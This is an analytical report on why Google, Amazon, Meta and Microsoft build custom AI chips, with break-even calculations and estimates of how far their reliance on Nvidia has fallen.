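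Bank of America has estimated that Meta could save $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) lists the assumptions: Meta spends about $200 billion on 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity, 60% of that goes to chips, and Meta's own chips cost about 40% less than bought ones. Multiplied together, these figures give savings of $48 billion, not the $8.5 billion Duprey reports. The lower figure makes sense if Meta's chips replace only about 18% of the GPUs it would otherwise buy. That is roughly one gigawatt out of five or six, in line with Meta's stated plans for MTIA.

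### Scarce GPUs and limited power

Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand. In August 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had secured enough supply to grow by 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and that customers wanted more than that. The trade publication Manufacturing Dive reports that Nvidia expects the shortage to last at least until then. Amazon is short of capacity too. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) quotes Jassy as saying that the company could not meet all demand in 2026 and probably would not in 2027.

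Under these conditions, a custom chip can be worth having even if it is no cheaper than a GPU. Amazon sells new capacity as fast as it can install it, so it would lose revenue by waiting until next year for a better chip instead of installing one available this year.

The GPU shortage better explains why the companies expanded their chip programmes than why they started them. Google began designing its first TPU in 2013 and Meta began MTIA 100 in 2020, both before ChatGPT set off the rush for GPUs.

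Electricity is also scarce. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. When a site has no power to spare, its owner can serve more users only by getting more tokens from each megawatt.

But the evidence that custom chips use power more efficiently is mixed. MTIA 200 did no more work per watt than GPUs. The newer chips look better, judging by Microsoft's figures for Maia 200 and the planned bandwidth per watt of MTIA 450. Saving power is therefore a more convincing motive for the current generation than for the early ones.

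### A break-even calculation

The prices in this example are illustrative. A company spends $1 billion on designing a chip and writing its software. A GPU costs $30,000 and the custom chip costs $12,000. If the company needs n custom chips to do the work of one GPU, the number of GPUs it must replace to recover its money is

fixed cost ÷ (GPU price − n × custom chip price)

If the two chips are equally fast, each replacement saves $18,000, and the project pays for itself after about 56,000 chips. If it takes two custom chips to match one GPU, the saving shrinks to $6,000. The company must then replace about 167,000 GPUs with about 333,000 custom chips to break even. At two and a half custom chips per GPU, the company never recovers the project's cost.

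The $12,000 price is plausible. At Nvidia's average margin, a $30,000 GPU costs about $7,600 to make. If a custom chip cost the same to make, the $12,000 price would leave about $4,400 for a design partner.

The fixed cost is harder to check, because none of the four companies publishes its own. NVIDIA (2026) spent $7.05 billion on research and development in a single quarter, but that covers its whole product range. Meta paid more than $2.5 billion for the chip start-up Rivos alone. If the fixed cost is higher than $1 billion, the break-even point rises in proportion.

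Published estimates of the price gap can replace the assumed one. The table keeps the $30,000 GPU and the $1 billion fixed cost.

| Basis for the saving | Saving per GPU replaced | GPUs to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Example: equal speed at $12,000 | $18,000 | 56,000 |
| Broadcom: custom chips at half the cost | $15,000 | 67,000 |
| Bank of America on Meta: 40% cheaper | $12,000 | 83,000 |
| Amazon on Trainium2: 30% better price-performance | $6,900 | 144,000 |
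| Example: two custom chips per GPU | $6,000 | 167,000 |

Broadcom sells custom chips and Amazon rents them out, so both have an interest in reporting large savings. Meta's 44% saving on MTIA 200 is the best documented, but it applies to recommendation models.

**Running costs.** If the two custom chips together draw a kilowatt more than the GPU they replace, the extra electricity costs around $3,500 over five years of continuous use, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Five years is about the working life that Amazon assumes for its chips. The extra cost cuts the saving from $6,000 to $2,500 and raises the break-even point to about 400,000 GPUs.

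The extra kilowatt also needs a place in a data centre. Under Bank of America's assumptions, $80 billion goes to everything other than chips, or about $14,500 per kilowatt. Amazon expects its data centres to last more than 30 years, so a five-year chip's share might be a sixth of that, or $2,400. This removes nearly all of the remaining saving.

Maia 200 draws 650 watts less than Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra at a similar 8-bit speed. By the same calculation, that difference would be worth about $3,900 per chip.

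Companies can move a GPU to other work when demand for one service falls, but a custom chip may not be usable for anything else. If a $12,000 custom chip is as fast as a GPU but useful only 60% as often, it effectively costs $20,000, and the break-even point rises from 56,000 to 100,000. At 40%, the custom chip saves no money. A chip that becomes obsolete after three years instead of five loses as much value as one that is useful only 60% as often.

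Maia 200 was delayed by at least six months. If Nvidia releases a GPU that is twice as fast for the same price during a delay, a chip meant to match one GPU now matches half of one, and the break-even point triples to 167,000. MTIA 400 is in a similar position, with less than half of Rubin's memory bandwidth, although Rubin probably costs more than its predecessor did.

**Cancellation.** Meta made little use of MTIA 100 and dropped Olympus. If one project in four fails after the company has spent the full $1 billion, the successful ones have to recover that loss too. Each successful project must then replace an average of 74,000 GPUs instead of 56,000. The company also has to find GPUs at short notice for the work it had planned for the cancelled chip.

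Only very large buyers can recover these upfront costs. A company that needs 10,000 GPUs would pay $300 million for them, so it could not recover $1 billion even if its custom chips cost nothing to make. In October, Amazon was installing one AI chip every 14 seconds, a rate of 56,000 in nine days and 333,000 in under eight weeks. That rate includes Nvidia's chips, but Trainium made up over half of the AI chips Amazon received in the year to April.

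Meta's volumes should also be large enough to recover its design costs if it deploys the gigawatt it has promised, but releasing a new chip every six months means paying for two designs a year. If each design cost $1 billion, Meta would have to replace 111,000 GPUs a year to cover them, even at the most favourable saving in the table. Reusing chiplets, racks and software should keep the actual cost of each generation below that. Microsoft has not said how many Maia chips it has installed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the programme has paid for itself.

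### Bargaining power

A custom chip can also help a company negotiate with its suppliers. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts in 2026 that the company's chips would provide "long term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage", according to Duprey. If a company buying 500,000 GPUs at $30,000 each got a 10% discount because it had an alternative, it would save $1.5 billion before installing any of its own chips. That is more than the fixed cost in the earlier example.

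Nvidia's accounts show no sign of such discounts. Its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, while all four companies were expanding their chip programmes. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, but fnnews (2026) gives the price of memory as the direct cause. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which suggests higher prices. An average margin can hide concessions to a few large customers, and a buyer may ask for earlier delivery instead of a lower price. But during a shortage, Nvidia can find another buyer for any GPU that a hyperscaler turns down, so threatening to buy fewer gives the hyperscaler little bargaining power. The threat should be more effective once supply catches up.

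Jassy compares Trainium to Graviton, the CPU that Amazon introduced in 2018, when virtually all of its cloud ran on Intel chips. He says that Graviton's price-performance is up to 40% better than that of competing x86 processors (the type Intel makes), and that 98% of AWS's 1,000 largest computing customers now use it. Graviton shows that Amazon can design a chip and persuade customers to adopt it. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, because moving an ordinary program to a new CPU often takes little more than recompiling it, whereas a large AI model may need new kernels and months of tuning.

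### Why inference suits custom chips

A custom chip is more likely to break even on work that is large in volume and unlikely to change suddenly, such as inference for popular services. The number of tokens customers process on Amazon's Bedrock service grew nearly 17-fold in a year, according to 鲍, and most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium. Traffic varies over the day in a pattern that operators can plan for.

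The same model also runs on thousands of chips for months. Suppose engineers spend $5 million tuning a model and make it 10% faster. If it runs on 10,000 chips at $12,000 each, they save about $11 million of hardware, but if it runs on 100 chips, they save only about $110,000. Coburn and colleagues report that a small number of models use a large share of Meta's data-centre capacity.

Inference also needs relatively few kinds of operation. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication and attention, and the rest is a handful of other operations, such as softmax and normalisation. Training needs all of these, plus operations to calculate how each weight should change, and it needs more communication between chips. Researchers also keep trying new operations and want each one to work as soon as they write it.

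Faults also do less damage during inference than during training. If an inference server fails, the operator can send its users to another one, but a fault in a large training job can stop thousands of chips. An operator can therefore introduce a new inference chip gradually, as Meta did in its A/B tests of MTIA 200.

Hyperscalers don't have to run everything on their own chips. Coburn and colleagues write that Meta chose not to extend MTIA 200 to cover every model, because this could have made it worse at its main job, and GPUs were available for the rest. A chip vendor has less freedom to leave some models unsupported, since its customers want to run many different ones. Meta and Microsoft fit the division of labour described by Tom's Hardware, in which custom chips take predictable inference and GPUs keep training, but Google trains Gemini on TPUs and Amazon sells Trainium for both training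 and inference.

### Models change faster than chips

The main objection to custom chips is that the workload they are designed for may soon change. A chip takes about two years to design and must then remain useful for another five or six, so engineers who start on one in 2026 have to guess what models will need until about 2033. That is longer than the four years since the release of ChatGPT, which made large language models a mass-market product.

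MTIA 200 is evidence for both sides of this argument. After Meta had fixed the design, its researchers developed a recommendation model called HSTU, which treats a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. HSTU needs 10 to 100 times as much computation per request as Meta's most demanding earlier recommendation models. Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 200 could still run HSTU-based ranking models efficiently with small batches. The chip was also cheaper than GPUs for the advertising model that grew almost sevenfold in complexity while Meta was moving it to the chip.

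MTIA 200 therefore handled larger versions of the work it was designed for, but not language models, which need far more memory bandwidth. Current custom accelerators face a similar risk. A new kind of model with unusual operations could leave them at a disadvantage to GPUs, as Huang argues, though they would probably handle larger mixture-of-experts models, which mainly need more of the same memory and links.

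Coburn and colleagues recommend designing for flexibility without adding too much complexity, but flexibility takes up chip area and raises the price. A company can also protect itself by owning GPUs. If new models don't suit its custom chip, it can run them on the GPUs and use the chip for older and smaller models. This works as long as enough of the old work remains, which is more likely at a company with billions of users than at one that serves a single model.

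### The suppliers behind the four programmes

Each of the four companies decides what its chips should do but relies on other companies for much of the remaining work, including manufacturing.

Broadcom turns a customer's design into a chip that a factory can make. It supplies ready-made parts such as circuits for fast links, designs the physical layout, and manages manufacturing and testing. It does this for Google's TPUs and for Meta's MTIA chips, under a contract that runs through 2029. Tom's Hardware reports that it has also agreed to help OpenAI build 10 gigawatts of custom chips. Its fee is part of the price of each chip, so its customers replace some of their dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Broadcom.

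Marvell, Broadcom's main rival in this business, helped Amazon develop Trainium2 and signed a five-year supply agreement with AWS in December 2024. Amazon's Annapurna Labs does more of the design work than most customers. Press reports have also linked Marvell to Microsoft's Maia, but Microsoft says little about its design partners.

TSMC makes the processor dies for all four programmes and for Nvidia's main GPUs. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which mounts processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. Packaging needs its own factories, so a shortage of packaging capacity can delay chips even when there are plenty of dies. That capacity has been tight since 2023, and Nvidia uses more of it than any other company.

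Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links TSMC's capacity to Amazon's decision to sell Trainium outside its cloud. One possible reason is that outside sales would let Amazon place larger orders, which give a customer a stronger claim on a factory's output.

Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM in large quantities. Amazon changed suppliers between Trainium2 and Trainium3, but it can only choose among these three. Custom chips do little to ease the shortage, because they need about as much memory as the GPUs they replace. MTIA 450 and Rubin each have 288 GB, the same as two Trainium3 chips combined. A gigawatt of MTIA 450 modules would need around 200 million gigabytes of HBM.

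Nvidia has also reserved much of the supply in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. The commitments cover many components besides memory and packaging, but few other companies could match them. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip to avoid waiting for GPUs still has to wait behind Nvidia for HBM and space in TSMC's factories.

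Higher memory prices therefore affect all of these companies. Millward reports that the cost of memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026, even though the company has a large chip programme.

Rising HBM prices can even reduce the advantage of a custom chip. Suppose that HBM for either chip in the break-even example becomes $2,000 more expensive, which raises the cost of the custom chip from $12,000 to $14,000. The saving stays at $18,000 if Nvidia raises its price by the same amount, but falls to $16,000 if Nvidia accepts a lower margin and keeps its price at $30,000. Nvidia's margin forecast suggests that it will absorb part of the increase for now, which it can afford to do with a 75% margin.

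### Did the companies decide independently?

Tom's Hardware wrote in March 2026 that the four companies had "all independently reached the same conclusion". There is no evidence that they coordinated, and their initial reasons differed. Google feared that voice search would force it to double its data centres, Meta wanted cheaper recommendations, and Amazon wanted to offer cloud customers a lower price. Their early designs also differed. MTIA 200 relied on a large SRAM and cheap LPDDR memory, while Google used HBM from its second TPU onward.

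The companies decided one after another, so the later ones could see what the earlier ones had done. Google published a detailed account of its first TPU in 2017, before Amazon announced Inferentia, Meta began designing MTIA 100 or Microsoft announced Maia 100. Coburn and colleagues at Meta cite published work on the chips of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They describe in-house design as a trend among large technology companies and expect it to grow. These citations show that Meta's engineers knew what the others were doing, though they don't prove that Meta copied anything.

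Some features have spread from one company to another. Amazon's Trainium2 had systolic arrays and a torus network, which Google had used earlier. Meta and Microsoft helped write the open standard for MX number formats, which Trainium3 also uses. Engineers have also moved between companies. AWS hired the engineer who had led Google's work on running PyTorch on TPUs, and Jonathan Ross, who worked on the first TPU, founded Groq and then joined Nvidia.

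Much of the similarity between these chips would have arisen without copying. All four companies faced Nvidia's prices, and their chips had to read a model's weights from memory for every token. Engineers working separately on that problem are likely to choose a lot of HBM, low-precision number formats and fast links between chips, all of which Nvidia's GPUs also have.

The four companies' decisions to build their own chips are weaker evidence that custom chips save money than four independent decisions would be. The companies learned from one another and face the same prices, and two of them work with a design partner that profits when customers choose custom chips. Each company's own cost figures are better evidence. The companies could also all be making the same mistake, for instance by planning chips for 2027 that need more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than its three manufacturers can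 supply.

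## How far reliance on Nvidia has fallen

All four companies are adding computing capacity so fast that Nvidia's share of it can fall while their spending on Nvidia chips rises. Neither that share nor that spending shows whether a company could manage without Nvidia.

### A falling share with rising purchases

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The table shows a hypothetical company that expands at this rate and moves part of its buying to its own chip.

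| New computing power per year | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From Nvidia | 80 units | 150 units |
| From the company's own chip | 20 units | 100 units |
| Total | 100 units | 250 units |
| Nvidia's share | 80% | 60% |

The company buys five times as much of its own chip as before, and Nvidia's share falls by 20 percentage points, but the company still buys 88% more computing power from Nvidia. To keep its Nvidia purchases at the original 80 units, it would have to cut Nvidia's share to 32% in a single year. Spending rises more slowly than computing power because newer chips usually do more per dollar. If Nvidia's price per unit of computing power fell by 30%, the company would spend about 31% more on Nvidia chips.

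Suppose 120 of the 150 Nvidia units train models or serve cloud customers who want CUDA, and the company's own chip can do neither job. The company can then replace at most 30 units, however cheap its chip is.

### Computing power by chip designer and owner

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of who designed and who owns the world's AI chips. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. One Google Ironwood chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

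Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. The other figures below follow from that total and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

| Chip designer | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | almost 4 million (range 3.1–4.5 million) | about 20% |
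| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | about 0.9 million | 4–5% |
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei together | about 15 million | about 75% |

Nvidia must account for most of the last row. Huawei's share is small, since Chinese customers own just over 5% of the total, including their Nvidia chips. Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia supplied most of the computing power of every large American hyperscaler except Google.

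The estimates leave out Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. Epoch AI says the two companies make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do. Leaving them out hardly affects the totals, since an MTIA 200 counts as about 0.18 H100-equivalents. Even 500,000 of them would add about 90,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the world's computing power.

Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents, or about 9 million without Google. Trainium2 would make up roughly a tenth of those 9 million, and nearly all the rest would be GPUs.

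### How reliable the estimates are

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI bases its estimates mainly on analysts' reports and on chip companies' revenue divided by estimated prices. For TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Trainium. In most of its 90% ranges, the top is about twice the bottom.

Some corrections have been nearly that large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that new assumptions raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36% in January 2026. In March, the estimated number of Trainium2 chips was lowered from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, based on figures from Amazon.

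Measuring in H100-equivalents also favours some chips over others, because the unit counts arithmetic and ignores memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. Nvidia's Rubin counts as almost 9 and Meta's MTIA 450 as 3.5, although their bandwidth is nearly the same. As companies deploy more chips designed for inference, this measure will increasingly understate what those chips contribute.

The end-of-2025 figures are also quickly going out of date. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in 2026 will have about 1.5 times the combined computing power of all those sold before.

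Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, half that of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025. At the growth rate above, chip companies would have sold roughly 8 million H100-equivalents worldwide that quarter. TPUs would then account for about a quarter of new computing power, compared with a fifth of the total at the end of 2025. This suggests a modest shift towards Google's chips, but the calculation is too rough to prove one.

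### Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, 23% more than the $48.7 billion they spent in the previous quarter (S&P Global, 2026).

Other data-centre customers, such as smaller cloud companies, spent $47.5 billion, up 195% over the year according to secwatch.observer. Together with the growth in total data-centre revenue, this implies that hyperscale customers spent about $35 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Their spending therefore rose by about 70%, but their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56%.

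Custom chips may be one reason hyperscalers' spending with Nvidia grew more slowly than other customers'. Nvidia's limited supply may be another, since its sales to each group partly reflect which customers it chose to serve.

Nvidia's finance chief said in August that about half of its data-centre business came from customers other than the hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). But Nvidia's hyperscale revenue understates how much the hyperscalers depend on its chips, because they also pay indirectly for some of the chips sold to other customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta rents capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave, and that Microsoft rents from smaller clouds and resells the capacity to its own customers.

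Nvidia discloses little about its largest customers. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reports that one unnamed direct customer provided 16% of revenue, or about $15 billion, in the quarter that ended in July. Over the first half of the financial year, three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. These could be hyperscalers, but Nvidia also sells directly to manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so the percentages don't show how much any hyperscaler spent.

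### Meta

Meta signed long-term agreements with Nvidia and AMD in February 2026. Nvidia announced that Meta would deploy millions of its Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. AMD announced a deal for up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs over several generations, about six times Meta's initial commitment to MTIA. If Meta carries out these plans, much of its move away from Nvidia will be to AMD's GPUs.

Meta is also buying more kinds of equipment from Nvidia. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reproduces Nvidia's November statement that Meta plans to expand its use of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, CPUs and networking. Nvidia says Meta will use them for training, inference and AI agents. A company that builds its data centres around one supplier's network and CPUs may find it harder to switch GPU suppliers later.

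AMD may also make a special GPU for Meta. Shilov (2026), in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, describes a reported version of the MI400 intended for recommendation systems, with 144 GB of HBM instead of the usual 432 GB. Less HBM could make the chip much cheaper, but also less useful for other work. In the earlier example with 70 billion one-byte weights and 8,000 tokens of context per user, 144 GB has room for 56 users, while 432 GB has room for 276.

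If the report is right, Meta could get a chip suited to its workload without paying for a complete design. The AMD chip would also compete with Meta's own hardware, since MTIA 300 already trains recommendation models.

By October 2026, Meta was using Google's TPUs to serve AI models in production, Tom's Hardware reported. SemiAnalysis had earlier identified Meta as a big TPU customer, but the number of chips is not public. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so its estimate of Meta's computing power excludes TPUs that Meta rents from Google. Nvidia's share of the chips Meta uses may therefore be lower than its share of the chips Meta owns.

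Meta's initial MTIA commitment of one gigawatt is about 7% of the 14 gigawatts of computing capacity it plans for 2027. Nvidia won't supply all of the remaining 93%, which includes AMD's GPUs and may include rented TPUs and servers that don't run AI.

The two figures may also measure different things. According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the AI chips inside it. If Meta's one gigawatt covers only the chips and the 14 gigawatts cover whole data centres, MTIA's share would be about 14%, rather than the 7% it would be if both figures covered the same equipment.

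The 14 gigawatts also include capacity that Meta built in earlier years. One gigawatt is about 18% of the 5 to 6 gigawatts that Bank of America assumed Meta would pay for in 2027. That share is a better guide to how much MTIA could reduce Meta's GPU purchases that year, provided the whole gigawatt arrives on time.

Power is an imperfect measure of computing too. One gigawatt of MTIA 400 or MTIA 450 modules, counting only the modules' own power, would provide about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.8 million for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's most advanced models, used about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 0.6 to 1.6 million. One gigawatt of MTIA would therefore be a lot of computing, although it is small compared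 with Meta's plans for 2027.

Meta could not replace Nvidia with MTIA alone, because none of the MTIA chips is mainly for training language models. To train them without Nvidia, Meta would most likely need AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Its contracts with several suppliers make that more feasible than it was a few years ago, but moving the work would still take time and engineering effort.

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

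**Google** relies on Nvidia the least. TPUs made up almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so other chips, mostly Nvidia's, made up about a fifth. The TPU estimate is uncertain, so that share could be from about 10% to almost 40%. Google could develop and run Gemini without Nvidia.

Google keeps buying Nvidia chips largely because its cloud customers want them. Nvidia said in November that Google's Vera Rubin service was generally available. Google also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI, so its own chips have not removed its need for outside capacity. SpaceX is building new systems with Nvidia hardware.

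**Amazon** receives more Trainium chips than Nvidia chips but probably gets less computing power from them. If Trainium made up 55% of the AI chips that arrived in the year to April 2026, and the rest were Nvidia Blackwells, Trainium would have supplied between about 25% and almost 40% of the new computing power. The lower figure is for Trainium2 alone and the higher is for Trainium3 alone, but Amazon received a mix of the two.

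Amazon does not publish what it spends on Nvidia chips, but it rents out Nvidia's newest systems alongside its own. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Trainium4 will support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion, so Nvidia could also earn money from some of Amazon's custom systems.

**Microsoft** appears to rely on Nvidia the most. Nvidia chips provided most of its computing power at the end of 2025, and Microsoft has not disclosed how many Maia chips it has installed. It is also one of AMD's main customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses estimates for 2024 that attribute most of AMD's AI GPU sales to Microsoft and Meta.

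Microsoft already runs Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks as well as older Nvidia systems. It plans to deploy several gigawatts of its own Maia chips from 2027, which could considerably reduce its reliance on Nvidia. Until then, Maia is mainly a cheaper way for Microsoft to run some of its own products.

### Does Nvidia keep training while custom chips take inference?

Many observers expect hyperscalers to move inference to custom chips and keep training on Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's accounts do not show whether this is happening because, as Blackwood points out, the company does not report training and inference revenue separately.

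Google is the clearest exception, since it trains Gemini on TPUs. Anthropic is a less certain one, because it uses Trainium for reinforcement learning but may not use custom chips for much of its pretraining. It also uses Nvidia GPUs and has recently gained access to more of them through cloud providers.

These two companies are a large part of the frontier. Epoch AI estimates the computing power that five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference:

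| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which use custom chips for at least part of their training, together account for about 45% of the total. Not all of that ran on custom chips, but the two developers' share is too large to treat as a minor exception.

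Nvidia has also kept a great deal of inference, including at OpenAI, which runs one of the world's largest AI services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as predominantly using Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training. If the same split applied in December, inference would have used around 870,000 H100-equivalents, mostly on Nvidia hardware.

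That is starting to change. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it plans to buy TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It has also committed to Trainium, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom is increasing shipments of OpenAI's own chip. Parekh adds that Anthropic has roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs, and that Oracle will become the first major cloud company besides Google to rent them out. These are mostly plans and contracts, so they are better evidence about the next few years than about the hardware running in December 2026.

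The expected split, with custom chips used for inference and Nvidia's for training, best fits Microsoft and Meta's generative AI plans, since both companies intend their newest chips mainly for inference. But Meta trains recommendation models on MTIA 300, and Nvidia sells the LPU only for inference. A company's reliance on Nvidia seems to depend more on its experience with its own chips than on whether the work is training or inference. Google has been training models on TPUs since 2017, while Meta and Microsoft are still expanding their first large deployments for language models.
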